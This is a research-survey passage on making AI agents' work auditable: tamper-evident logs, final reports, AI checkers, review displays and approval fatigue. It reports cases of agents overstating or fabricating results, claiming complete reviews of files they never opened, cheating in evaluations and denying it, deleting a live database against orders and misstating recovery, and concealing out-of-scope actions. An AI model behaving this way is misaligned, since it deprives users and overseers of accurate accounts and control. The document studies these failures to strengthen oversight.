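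Each entry should therefore record when the agent made the call and when the tool last read the underlying data. Many tools don't supply the read time, so the operator has to either change the tool or turn off its cache, which slows the work and puts more load on the database. Before steps that can't be undone, such as the send calls, a fresh search is usually worth the delay.

Notes that an agent keeps from one session to the next have the same problem over a longer period. The agent may remember that a customer prefers letters to email long after the customer has changed their mind. Wang and colleagues recommend storing each note with its source, its date and any later information that replaced it. None of the memory systems they reviewed fully handled conflicting notes or checked notes against evidence. A program can check, without outside information, whether the agent used a note after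 it was marked invalid.

### Logs that someone can change

The harness protects the log from the model, but not from the company that runs the harness. If a customer complains that a notice never came, the company could delete the record of the bounce from the trace. Wang and colleagues found no reported protection against such changes in any of the systems they reviewed. This matters little to an engineer looking for a fault in the company's own system, but an outside auditor has to trust the organisation being audited.

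A common way to make changes detectable is to chain the entries together with hashes:

hash of entry *n* = H(content of entry *n*, hash of entry *n* − 1)

H is a public formula that turns any text into a short code, called a hash. If someone edits call 7, its hash changes, and so does every later one. The company could recompute the whole chain after an edit, so it also has to send the latest hash regularly to an outsider, such as the auditor. The outsider learns nothing about the customers from the hash but can later detect that the log no longer matches it. Entries made since the last hash was sent remain unprotected. Sending hashes more often shortens that gap but adds work and another system that can fail.

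The chain shows only that nobody changed an entry after the deposit. If the harness left out a call or recorded it wrongly, the chain preserves the mistake. Logs kept by others can help reveal such mistakes. *Visibility into AI Agents* notes that the companies whose tools an agent uses can see its requests and keep their own logs. In the renewal example, the mail provider probably has its own list of the 12 bounces, which an auditor could compare with the trace. The agent should not have permission to write to the folder where the harness keeps the log, particularly if the agent can run programs.

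### Secrets and personal data

A complete trace of the renewal task contains the names and email addresses of 1,150 customers, possibly several times, because the harness adds each result to the prompt and may log the prompt at every step. Tool inputs may also include passwords. The log can become more attractive to attackers than the database, since it contains data from every system the agent used and engineers often have access to it.

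Passwords have no value to an auditor, so the harness should remove them before it writes the entry. Customer data is harder to handle, because if the harness blacks out every address, nobody can later tell whether a particular customer received a notice. It is better to log customer numbers and leave the names and addresses in the database, where stricter access rules apply. An investigation then takes longer, because the auditor needs permission to read both the log and the database. Replacing each address with its hash is less safe than it looks, since anyone with a list of likely addresses can hash them and compare the results.

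*Visibility into AI Agents* suggests restricting detailed logs to high-stakes areas, such as finance and law. It is often hard to tell in advance which runs will have high stakes, though. The renewal task seems routine, but a customer could lose a contract if the notice bounces.

Deleting records after a set period reduces the damage from a leak, but later complaints can't be checked against the deleted records. Different parts of the trace can be kept for different lengths of time. The company might delete full copies of prompts after a month but keep the list of customer numbers, send results and approvals until well after the January contracts have ended. Some laws also set minimum retention periods.

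Deletion conflicts with the hash chain, because an auditor can't verify an entry whose content has been deleted. One solution is to compute the chain from a hash of each entry's content instead of the content itself. The company can then delete the customer data and keep the hash, and an auditor can still verify the rest of the chain. The harness should mix a random number into each hash and delete that number with the data, so that nobody can recover an address by guessing. The auditor can still confirm that call 9 took place between calls 8 and 10, but can't find out who was on the list.

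## The agent's report when the work is done

The sales manager will probably never open the log, so the decision to accept the work rests on the agent's closing message.

### What a final report should contain

From the report, the reader should be able to decide whether to accept the work and what still needs attention. It therefore has to cover:

- what the agent did, with figures the reader can check;
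- what it didn't do or couldn't finish;
- where it departed from the approved plan;
- the assumptions the result still depends on;
- the checks it ran, with their results, and the checks it didn't run;
- lasting side effects and how to undo them.

For the renewal task, the report might read:

> I sent 1,150 renewal notices, one for each contract that ends in January 2027 according to the database. The mail program delivered 1,138, and 12 bounced (log entries 7 and 9). I didn't contact the 60 customers who have no end date in the database. The other 8,790 contracts end at another time. I need correct addresses for the 12 customers whose notices bounced, and a decision on the 60 before 1 January. Both lists of names are attached. I had planned to check whether the number of January contracts had changed before I started sending, but I didn't. The list dates from 10:02 am, so anyone who renewed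 after that may have received a notice. I also assumed that the end dates in the database are right and didn't compare them with the signed contracts. One of the first 50 notices bounced, which was within the limit of three, so I sent the rest. I can't tell whether any notices went to spam folders or who had already renewed in the billing system. I can't take the notices back, but if some were wrong, I can send a correction once you approve the wording. I didn't change any customer records.

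The figures account for every record in the database (1,138 + 12 + 60 + 8,790 = 10,000), so the manager can see that no group of customers is missing from the count. The harness could fill in the delivery counts from the log so that the model can't get them wrong. The report doesn't repeat why the agent left out the 60 customers, because the agent already explained this in its assumption entry.

Compare it with this version:

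> I've sent the renewal notice to every customer with a January end date in the database. I tried a small batch first and checked for returned mail before sending the rest. Both mailings ran without errors.

Every sentence is true, including the one saying the mail program ran without errors, since the program treats a bounced message as an ordinary result. But the manager would conclude that every January customer now knows about the deadline, when 12 of them received nothing and some of the other 60 may have needed a notice. Comparing each sentence with the trace wouldn't reveal what the agent left out.

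Reports leave out most of the work. In the 5,851 programming sessions studied in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, the typical session had 59 actions and the typical report made four claims. Reports referred to an average of about 9% of the actions. A report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log, so the agent has to choose what to include based on its consequences. For example, the 12 bounces matter more to the manager than the 1,138 deliveries.

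*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) recommends that each claim of success state the version of the work it covers, the conditions of the check, the record that supports it and anything still unverified. In one of the paper's cases, an agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that it would start normally, but it hung when the user next tried it. An accurate report would have given the test result and added that nobody had yet tried the plugin in the real program.

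An agent can also be too cautious. One agent reported that it had added a tooltip in seven places, but in one of them it had added only supporting code. Withdrawing the whole claim would have removed the error, but it would also have left out the six tooltips the agent did add. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest marking reports down for excessive hedging as well as for false claims.

### How agents misreport their work

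Early examples were blatant. *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (April 2025), by the research group Transluce, describes how OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run Python code when it had no tool for doing so. In one conversation, it said it had used a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT. Three months later, an agent on the programming platform Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it not to change anything. It then told Lemkin that the data couldn't be restored. Lemkin tried anyway and recovered the data, which he would have lost if he had believed the agent.

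More recent misreports tend to exaggerate real work. Yang and colleagues compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with the records of the work. In 162 reports (37%), they found at least one claim that the records contradicted or didn't support, and in 57 they found three or more. The sessions come from developers who chose to publish their logs, so the rate may differ inside companies.

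The researchers examined 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. About 69% overstated what the agent had achieved. Another 13% misdescribed something the agent had observed, 12% gave a faulty technical explanation, and 8% credited work or results to the wrong source, file or version. A few claims belong to two groups. Users can challenge only what they notice, so the true proportions may differ.

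In many of these cases, the evidence was real but didn't support the conclusion. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong place, so the user never received the update they had asked for. Another reported that a new version was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had examined the old version. Anyone who looked only for passing tests would have accepted both reports.

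After a user objected, sorting out the problem took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded working time. Half the cases took less than 5.6 minutes. These figures don't include misreports that nobody caught.

### Claims of a complete review

An agent may also claim to have read files it never opened. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested 12 models on five tasks that required reading a whole set of files, such as a security audit of a billing service. The files were short enough for each model to process all at once, and the instructions asked the agents to report how they had scoped the review. The researchers planted defects in the files and counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else.

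| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32% |
| Left files unopened and disclosed it | 152 | 77% |
| Left files unopened and didn't mention it | 213 | 42% |
| Left files unopened but claimed a complete review | 409 | 58% |

The agents left at least one file unopened in 68% of the runs, and 80% of the reports on those runs were misleading. That share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents that admitted to gaps had missed the most defects, so an honest report doesn't mean the work was thorough. But its reader knows that someone still has to check the unopened files.

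Requiring agents to use subagents led to more complete reviews. But when a review was still incomplete, the main agent failed to disclose the gap in 83 to 100% of cases, depending on the model. The main agent may have trusted what its subagents told it. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

In Smyth and colleagues' study, 55% of all runs, including those with complete reviews, ended in a misleading report. Yang and colleagues found an unfaithful claim in 37% of reports. The studies used different definitions, and Smyth and colleagues deliberately made their tasks demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. The 37% figure is probably the better guide to everyday programming.

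Smyth and colleagues suspect that training causes the misleading reports. If the grader can't distinguish finished work from a convincing claim that it's finished, the model can learn to make the claim without finishing the work. They didn't test this, but OpenAI gave a similar explanation for o3's invented actions. In response, OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for reporting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change and still produced misleading reports on 94% of their incomplete reviews. That doesn't show the training had no effect, because it used impossible tasks, while reviewing many files is only tedious.

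*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) lends some support to the explanation, because it found that AI judges treated confident closing messages as evidence of completion. Among agents that explicitly signal when they have finished, 76% of failures on a set of tasks in personal apps came with a claim of success. False success was more common on easier tasks because agents claimed success after very little exploration.

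Agents' admissions of failure seem more reliable than their claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other agents, nine final reports contradicted the record, and all nine claimed completion. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, vouched for the final version of a program, which it had never run. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure contradicted the record. But the sample is small. If one such report in ten were wrong, there would still be an 11% chance of finding no errors among 21.

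### When a tool fails

When a tool call fails, the agent can report the failure or make up the missing result. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) tested six models on tasks in which a tool had visibly failed. When the models had no instructions about failures, 23% of responses claimed success and 28% contained made-up details. Three of the models falsely claimed success in 85% of cases when the prompt forced a choice, but almost never when the prompt was neutral.

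*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents stated a value they didn't have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10 to 25% of cases. The rate depended mostly on whether the tool's reply marked the call as failed. When it did, agents generally reported the failure honestly. None of the nine prompts the study audited included instructions for handling a tool failure, and adding one sentence that named a failure state cut dishonest answers about tenfold.

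Operators can apply this fairly easily. If the mail program labelled the result with 11 bounces as "partly failed" and the agent's instructions required it to report every such label, the agent would be less likely to write "ran without errors".

### Shortcuts the report should disclose

Sometimes the agent does get the result, but in a way the user wouldn't have allowed. Suppose the mail provider blocks the sales address after 500 messages, and the agent sends the rest from a colleague's account. The notices arrive and the totals are correct, so a report that covers only results would look complete.

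Such shortcuts need their own line in the report. Even if agents took shortcuts in only 1% of tasks, a company that gave them 5,000 tasks would have about 50 results that depended on one. Unless the agents disclosed these shortcuts, someone would have to search all 5,000 traces to find them.

Several models tried shortcuts more often than that in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, described in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. The models had to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system, within set rules. Every model tried to cheat at least some of the time, for example by searching the internet for the solution or attacking a computer that wasn't part of the task. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 11.4 to 14.1% for three GPT models, over 475 runs each.

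When AISI asked the models afterwards, they didn't reliably acknowledge what they had done. They called it wrong less than half the time, and some insisted it was allowed, perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules. An agent's statement that it took no shortcuts is therefore weak evidence. It is better to ask which accounts, websites and permissions the agent used, because an engineer can check the answer against the trace.

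Some agents go further and hide what they have done. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by the evaluation group METR, lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. In 25 of them, the agent exceeded its scope and took some step to avoid detection or conceal its actions. METR collected notable incidents, so these numbers don't show how often agents do this.

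### Training models to confess

If training rewards models for looking successful, one remedy is to reward honesty separately. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After answering, the model receives a system message requesting a confession, a second report in which it lists the instructions it should have followed, judges whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about.

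During training, a separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. This score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting that it broke a rule. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare this to an anonymous tip line. Willison (2026) quotes their explanation that a model can report itself and still keep the reward for the bad answer.

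In one example, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model doesn't count reliably, so it writes "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence. The first sentence is marked "(12)" but has 11 words. In its confession, the model reports that it didn't meet the requirement.

OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, it broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases, including those in which it followed its instructions. If it broke an instruction in 20% of cases, for example, then it failed to confess in 22% of those cases (4.4 ÷ 20).

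In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge to reward both the answers and the confessions. The model's answers became less accurate as it learned to fool the judge, but its confessions became more honest. By the end, it admitted nearly every failure to comply. OpenAI argues that this happened because telling the truth is usually easier than inventing a consistent story with evidence to match. That may be less true of more capable models. OpenAI also calls the work a proof of concept because it used relatively little data and computing power.

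Confessions also don't prevent bad behaviour, and they depend on the model recognising it. According to OpenAI, almost all the missed confessions occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realised its mistake. A renewal agent trained this way might well confess that "ran without errors" concealed 12 bounces, but it couldn't report the 60 customers without an end date if it had never noticed them.

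### Having another model check the work

A second model can look for mistakes that the agent missed or didn't mention. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the reports and the traces and asked it to find unfaithful claims. It found 60% of the ones the researchers had identified. When they gave it a procedure based on their list of typical misreports, it found 87%, and 91% of its alarms were correct. In one false alarm, the agent had reported that an installation command created a file, which that command normally does. The checker flagged the claim because nobody had confirmed the file was there.

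These results are encouraging, but the researchers tested the checker against their own labels, so it may share their blind spots. An AI checker can also be far too lenient. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, a smaller model judged 67% of sampled claims to be supported by the log, while a human reader found support for only 36%. In one case, an agent had reported that all tests passed when it had searched the test files but never run them. The study's conclusions do not rely on the model's verdicts.

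A checker of this kind examines the claims in a report, so it would probably pass the misleading renewal report, in which every claim is true. To catch such a report, a checker has to find what the user should know but hasn't been told. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentMonBench to test this ability. The benchmark has three parts, each with 100 examples from software engineering.

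| Part | How the researchers made it | What the checker has to find |
|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Deleted 484 requirements from task descriptions but left the finished programs unchanged | Important behaviour in the program that the description no longer covers |
| SilentSwap | Changed five behaviours in each program so that it still passed its existing tests | The 500 changes |
| FeedbackTrace | Cut off real sessions just before the user objected to something | The decision the user objected to |

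In one SpecGAP example, the missing requirement is how to score unanswered questions, a choice that can reverse a ranking of AI models. In a SilentSwap example, a program that should accept only exact answers now accepts answers with a similar meaning. In a FeedbackTrace example, an agent doing a cleanup chose a method that risked deleting data the user wanted to keep.

### The evidence graph

Sun and colleagues also tested a way to make the checker's job easier, the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph. An ordinary program builds the graph without using a language model. For a trace, it works in four steps:

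1. It divides the trace into pieces of evidence. Each piece is either a paragraph the agent wrote or a tool call with its result, and keeps its place in the original.
2. It groups the pieces that belong to one activity as a demand, the actions taken and the agent's response.
3. It groups related activities by task and links tasks that follow or refer to one another.
4. It presents these groups to the checker, which decides what the user should know.

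For the renewal task, the graph would put the manager's request beside the search result, the two send results and the agent's "All done!". The bounces would then be next to the claim that the mailings ran without errors, instead of hundreds of lines away. For program code, the graph groups conditions, operations and results, and links each part of the program to the parts it calls or supplies with data.

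The table gives two scores for each part of AgentMonBench, the first with the original material and the second with the graph. The scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how well the model identified the missing requirements, located the changed lines of code and described the decision that drew the objection.

| Model | Missing requirements | Changed lines | Disputed decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.250 → 0.326 | 0.403 → 0.455 | 0.460 → 0.485 |
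| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.275 → 0.392 | 0.417 → 0.623 | 0.513 → 0.508 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.456 → 0.505 | 0.464 → 0.671 | 0.480 → 0.493 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.328 → 0.331 | 0.294 → 0.425 | 0.378 → 0.480 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.376 → 0.372 | 0.262 → 0.492 | 0.415 → 0.480 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.123 → 0.218 | 0.288 → 0.408 | 0.258 → 0.280 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.494 → 0.558 | 0.555 → 0.681 | 0.420 → 0.505 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.481 → 0.526 | 0.560 → 0.708 | 0.443 → 0.518 |

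The graph raised 22 of the 24 scores. It helped most with locating changed lines, where the average gain was about 0.15, compared with about 0.05 for the other two. GPT-5.6 Sol located the changes much better with the graph, but its score for explaining what had changed stayed at 0.598. All eight models ran with their reasoning turned off or set to low, so they might do better at higher settings.

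Performance fell as the material got longer. Sun and colleagues divided the FeedbackTrace sessions into three groups by length and averaged the results of three models. In the shortest group, the models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 67% of sessions. In the longest group, where the typical session had about nine times as much text, they did so in 42%, or 53% with the graph. Without the graph, the average score for locating changed lines also fell, from 0.557 to 0.429. Longer sessions may also contain harder decisions, so length may not explain the whole decline.

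In these tests, the models knew there was something to find, but in ordinary use a checker must also recognise when there is nothing worth reporting. A further test used 50 sessions that contained a decision the user should know about and 50 that didn't. Without the graph, GPT-5.6 Luna raised an alarm in 90% of the first set and 88% of the second, so its alarms barely distinguished the two. GLM-5.3 with the graph separated them much better, at 54% and 16%.

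Even those rates would produce many false alarms. If 100 of every 1,000 sessions contained such a decision, GLM-5.3 would flag 54 of them, along with 144 of the other 900 sessions. Only about 27% of its alarms would be correct, and it would miss the other 46 sessions that contained such a decision.

A better search for evidence probably won't solve this. When three of the models failed on FeedbackTrace despite having the graph, the relevant evidence was always in the text they were given, but they didn't identify why the decision it described mattered.

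### A review step in Codex

Sun and colleagues also built the graph into a review step for OpenAI's Codex. The step makes Codex look for unclear instructions before it carries out a plan, and for unapproved changes and unsupported conclusions before it reports. They tried it on five research tasks based on problems that others had documented publicly. Codex did each task once with the review and once without it.

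| Task | Without the review | With the review |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best setting for a classifier, with no instruction on whether accuracy or recall matters more | Chose accuracy and mentioned this assumption afterwards | Asked first, and the user chose accuracy |
| Compare a new search method with an old one | Switched to a backup program and didn't notice that it used random numbers differently | Disclosed the difference, corrected it and repeated the run |
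| Choose the best version of a classifier | Reported a gain of 3.3 percentage points from extra training data | Found that 8 of the 80 extra examples came from the data used for scoring, and kept the old version |
| Check the connection to a live service | Reported that the check had passed | Disclosed that the check had used a stored reply and the live connection was still untested |
| Compare two ways of training a model | Recommended the one with the higher score | Disclosed that this one had received far more tuning |

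According to the paper's summary, Codex disclosed the key issues only with the review. That slightly overstates the classifier result, because Codex did report its assumption without the review, though only after acting on it. The review changed which version Codex delivered only in the case with contaminated training data. In the others, it mainly changed what the user knew about the result, which still helps someone who has to defend that result later.

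Five selected cases prove very little. The researchers knew what was wrong with each task before they began, and the review's checklist covers exactly these kinds of problems. An agent can behave differently each time it attempts a task, so with only one run under each condition, any difference could be due to chance. All five tasks contained a real problem, so they can't show how often the review would interrupt someone for no reason. The researchers also never simply told Codex to check its work again without the graph, which might have been enough to catch some of these problems.

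## Whether people can use what they are shown

A record prevents a mistake only if somebody reads it and draws the right conclusion. Experiments on how people use records measure four outcomes that are easy to confuse: how many errors people find, how long they take, how confident they are in their verdict, and how much they trust the agent. Suppose a new display lets the sales manager approve the renewal report in one minute instead of three, and with more confidence. If the manager still overlooks the 12 bounced notices, the display has made matters worse.

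### Experiments with robot operators

Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory studied this question before language-model agents existed. They started from situation awareness, a term from aviation for knowing what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next. In *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency* (2014), Chen, Procci and colleagues matched each of these three parts with something an agent should show its operator: its goals and plan, its reasoning, and its forecast, including how uncertain the forecast is.

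Mercado, Rupp and colleagues tested whether people can use what an agent shows them in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016). Participants directed a group of unmanned vehicles through 24 simulated missions. For each mission, an agent recommended one plan and offered a second as an alternative. Participants saw only basic information about the plans in one block of eight missions, the agent's reasoning as well in another, and both its reasoning and its uncertainty in a third. In three of the eight missions in each block, the agent's first choice was wrong because of outside information, such as intelligence reports or the commander's intent, so someone who always accepted it would have been right 62.5% of the time.

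When people saw more, they made better decisions and trusted the agent more. They took no longer to respond, and their workload didn't rise.

More information doesn't always help. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Wright, Chen and colleagues had people guide a convoy with advice from a route-planning agent that was wrong about a third of the time. People who saw the agent's reasons followed bad advice less often than people who saw none. When the display added details that were harder to interpret, people again accepted bad advice too often.

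These results only partly apply to language-model agents. The operators had the information they needed to catch the agent's mistakes, and they chose between two plans. A sales manager who remembers that a customer signed a two-year extension is in much the same position, but a manager facing a thousand log entries is not. The researchers also designed the explanations, whereas a language model writes its own and may get them wrong.

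### Displays for today's agents

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype which lets users edit the agent's plan. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants used the ordinary trace, a long list of actions with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts produced a wrong answer, most often because the agent failed to find the youth price and estimated it instead. This happened six times, and only three participants noticed.

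The second study compared three shorter displays: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a text with citations, and a specification, which listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions behind it. When the agent's answer was wrong, people judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the cited text and 65% with the specification. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. People spent almost nine minutes per task with the specification and about six and a half with the other displays. The tasks differed between displays, so the ranking is tentative.

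For the third study, the researchers linked the specification to the full trace, so that clicking an assumption led to the evidence for it. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, half with the old display and half with the new one. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but the published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The gain came from two correct answers that people had rejected with the old display.

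With the new display, people took 230 seconds on average to catch an error, instead of 271. When they missed one, their confidence was higher, at 4.8 instead of 3.6 on a seven-point scale. With so few participants, chance could explain the difference in time, and the difference in confidence was only just larger than chance would produce. Even so, it is a serious concern that the display may make people more confident when they are wrong.

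The green check marks may have contributed, because the researchers based them on the agent's own account. A requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a check mark. It would be safer if software added a check mark only when the trace contained evidence that the requirement was met. In the renewal task, "all customers notified" would stay unchecked as long as the mail program reported 12 bounced emails.

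A diagram of the finished work gave better results. *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Trace2Flow, a program that turns a trace into a diagram of connected steps. Users can open each step to see its inputs and outputs. Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed finished tasks, such as screening job applicants. Their judgments of whether the agent had succeeded were correct in 15 of 23 sessions with the diagram (65%) and 7 of 23 without it (30%).

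How much the diagram helped depended on the kind of error. In one task, a badly worded request sent the relevant news articles to a spreadsheet and the irrelevant ones to the team's chat channel. Five of six people with the diagram got the verdict right, compared with one of six without it, because the diagram showed the two paths leading to the wrong places. In another task, the agent accepted a fictional town as a place in Europe. The diagram helped little in that case (three of six were right with it, two of six without), because the structure of the work was correct. For the renewal notices, such a diagram would show that no step after the returned mail looked up the correct addresses.

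Comparing sources seemed to matter as much as the diagram. People who checked one source against another, such as the request against the output, were right in 17 of 23 sessions, while those who only looked at the output were right in 1 of 10. Careful people may be more likely to compare sources, so comparing them may not explain the whole difference. Every task in the study contained an error, so the results don't show whether the diagram would lead people to reject good work.

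Other researchers involve the user while the agent is still working. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) describes PISTA, an agent for Microsoft Excel that pauses whenever it changes data or makes a choice that affects later steps. It shows the formula it used and explains the step. The user can then ask a question, correct that step alone, or try an alternative without losing the original.

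Sixteen people did one task with PISTA and another with a plain version that made all its changes at once and summarised them. They met 53% of the requirements with PISTA and 50% without it. They found an average of 2.12 problems per session with PISTA and 1.75 without it, but the paper reports no significance test for that difference. PISTA had a clearer effect on understanding. When people explained what the agent had done and why, they made an average of 4.4 relevant points with PISTA and 2.9 without it.

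Participants also said they trusted PISTA more. Sabouri and colleagues see this trust as the result of checking. But one participant said that because of this trust, they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough", and the finished spreadsheets were hardly better.

The table sets the four outcomes side by side. A dash means that the study gave no comparable result.

| Study | What people saw | Errors found | Time | Confidence | Trust |
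|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues | Reasoning and uncertainty beside the plan | Better decisions | No increase | – | Higher |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | Requirements and assumptions linked to the trace | 13 of 24 with either display | Shorter when people caught an error | Higher, most of all when they missed one | – |
| Wu and colleagues | Diagram of the finished work | Correct verdicts rose from 30% to 65% | – | – | – |
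| Sabouri and colleagues | Pauses with explanations | 2.12 instead of 1.75 per session, possibly chance | – | – | Higher |

### What people do when they check

A good display can't help someone who doesn't know what to look for. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) recorded how 36 people with at least basic programming skills checked an agent's code. Each person did six short tasks. The code was correct in two, visibly failed an automatic check in two, and passed the check despite a hidden defect in two. The instructions explained that the check covered only basic functions.

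People fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, people did more than the required check, so laziness doesn't explain why they missed the defect. In 40 cases they examined a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. In five of the 35, they had that evidence in front of them but didn't realise what it meant.

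One task was to add up a customer's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds. People could rerun the supplied example or ask the agent to check its work, but neither would necessarily reveal the problem. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero. Similarly, if the sales manager asks the renewal agent "Are you sure?", it will probably give a reassuring answer, while adding up the records would expose the missing 60.

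People averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Part of the gap is time spent repairing the code. Even so, a display that speeds up review isn't necessarily an improvement, since it may save time by removing checks that people need.

Programming skill mattered more than experience with AI agents, which made no measurable difference. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Feedback may also have helped. After the first three tasks, people learned how well their solutions had done, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They didn't check more often in the second half, but their checks were better targeted. Some of the improvement could have come from ordinary practice.

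A visible failure also made people more alert, but perhaps not for long. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task with a failed check, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence of how fast attention fades.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the habit of approving an agent's permission requests without reading them because there are too many. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of requests. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), a blog post about data Anthropic released in August 2026, puts the figure at 97%, but reports that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them.

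A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would have a 97% approval rate. Rejections are equally ambiguous, since someone can reject a plan because they changed their mind about the design.

The same post describes an experiment that provides much better evidence. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent in isolated environments. Partway through, researchers replaced a routine request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. The rate was about 17% at the start of a session and 5% after more than 50 requests. A classifier, here a separate AI model that decides whether an action may go ahead, blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89%).

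The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so people may do better on their own computers. But tiredness during the session can't be the main cause of the misses. The share of dangerous commands that testers caught fell from 17 to 5%, so even those who had just started missed about five of every six. They may have arrived with the habit of clicking "approve", or they may not have understood what the command would do. Fewer requests would help with the habit but not with the lack of understanding.

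Many users turn off some of the requests. According to the post, by June 2026 nearly half of the people using Claude Code from the command line had added rules that let certain commands run without approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found in interviews with software practitioners that people tend to supervise an agent less as their confidence in it grows.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, from February 2026, examined how people supervise agents in ordinary use as they gain experience. According to jc-aiwiki's summary, people with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval of every action in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those with around 750 sessions. Over roughly the same range of experience, the rate at which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%.

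Experienced users therefore seem to stop approving each step and watch for trouble instead. This is plausible, but interruptions would rise even if people paid no more attention, because someone who has turned off approval requests can no longer stop the agent by refusing one and has to interrupt it. Anthropic cautions, in a passage reposted by The Greek Courier (2026), that Claude Code required manual approval by default. Some of the change may therefore reflect people adjusting the settings to suit preferences they already had. The figures also don't measure how many interruptions prevented a mistake.

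The agent also stops on its own. AI Agent Economy's *Claude Code Auto Mode* reports the study's main finding, that Claude Code pauses for clarification twice as often as people interrupt it. Anthropic adds that Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt only slightly more often on complex tasks. These pauses save the user some work. But these figures don't show that the agent stops at the right moments, and in tests by Trinh and colleagues, Claude Code seldom asked for information it needed.

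### Whether agents push people out of the loop

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that these problems get worse over time. In their phrase, "oversight degrades the overseer." Their argument has four steps:

1. An agent produces more text and actions than a person can follow, and the person has to supervise it while also trying to get their own work done.
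2. People respond with shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent explanation or assuming that code is correct because it passed its tests.
3. Because the agent does the work, people get less practice at it and lose the skills they need to recognise a mistake.
4. Developers may treat approvals as a sign of success and train the next model on them. The model then learns to write confident, easily skimmed plans that tired people approve, which weakens oversight further.

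The third step goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described the "ironies of automation" in 1983. The more reliably a machine runs, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are when something goes wrong.

The evidence for the first two steps is good. Anthropic's testers and the participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues failed in just this way. Interviews with 17 developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) give some support from real workplaces, although the developers gave their agents fairly small tasks and 12 of them worked at one company.

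The loss of skill is harder to establish. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies of other automated systems, developers' own accounts and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. None of this directly measures whether someone who supervises agents for a year becomes worse at it. The finding that skilled programmers fix more hidden defects does suggest that such a loss would leave more defects unfixed. The training loop in the fourth step is a reasonable warning, but the paper presents it as a possibility, not an observed effect.

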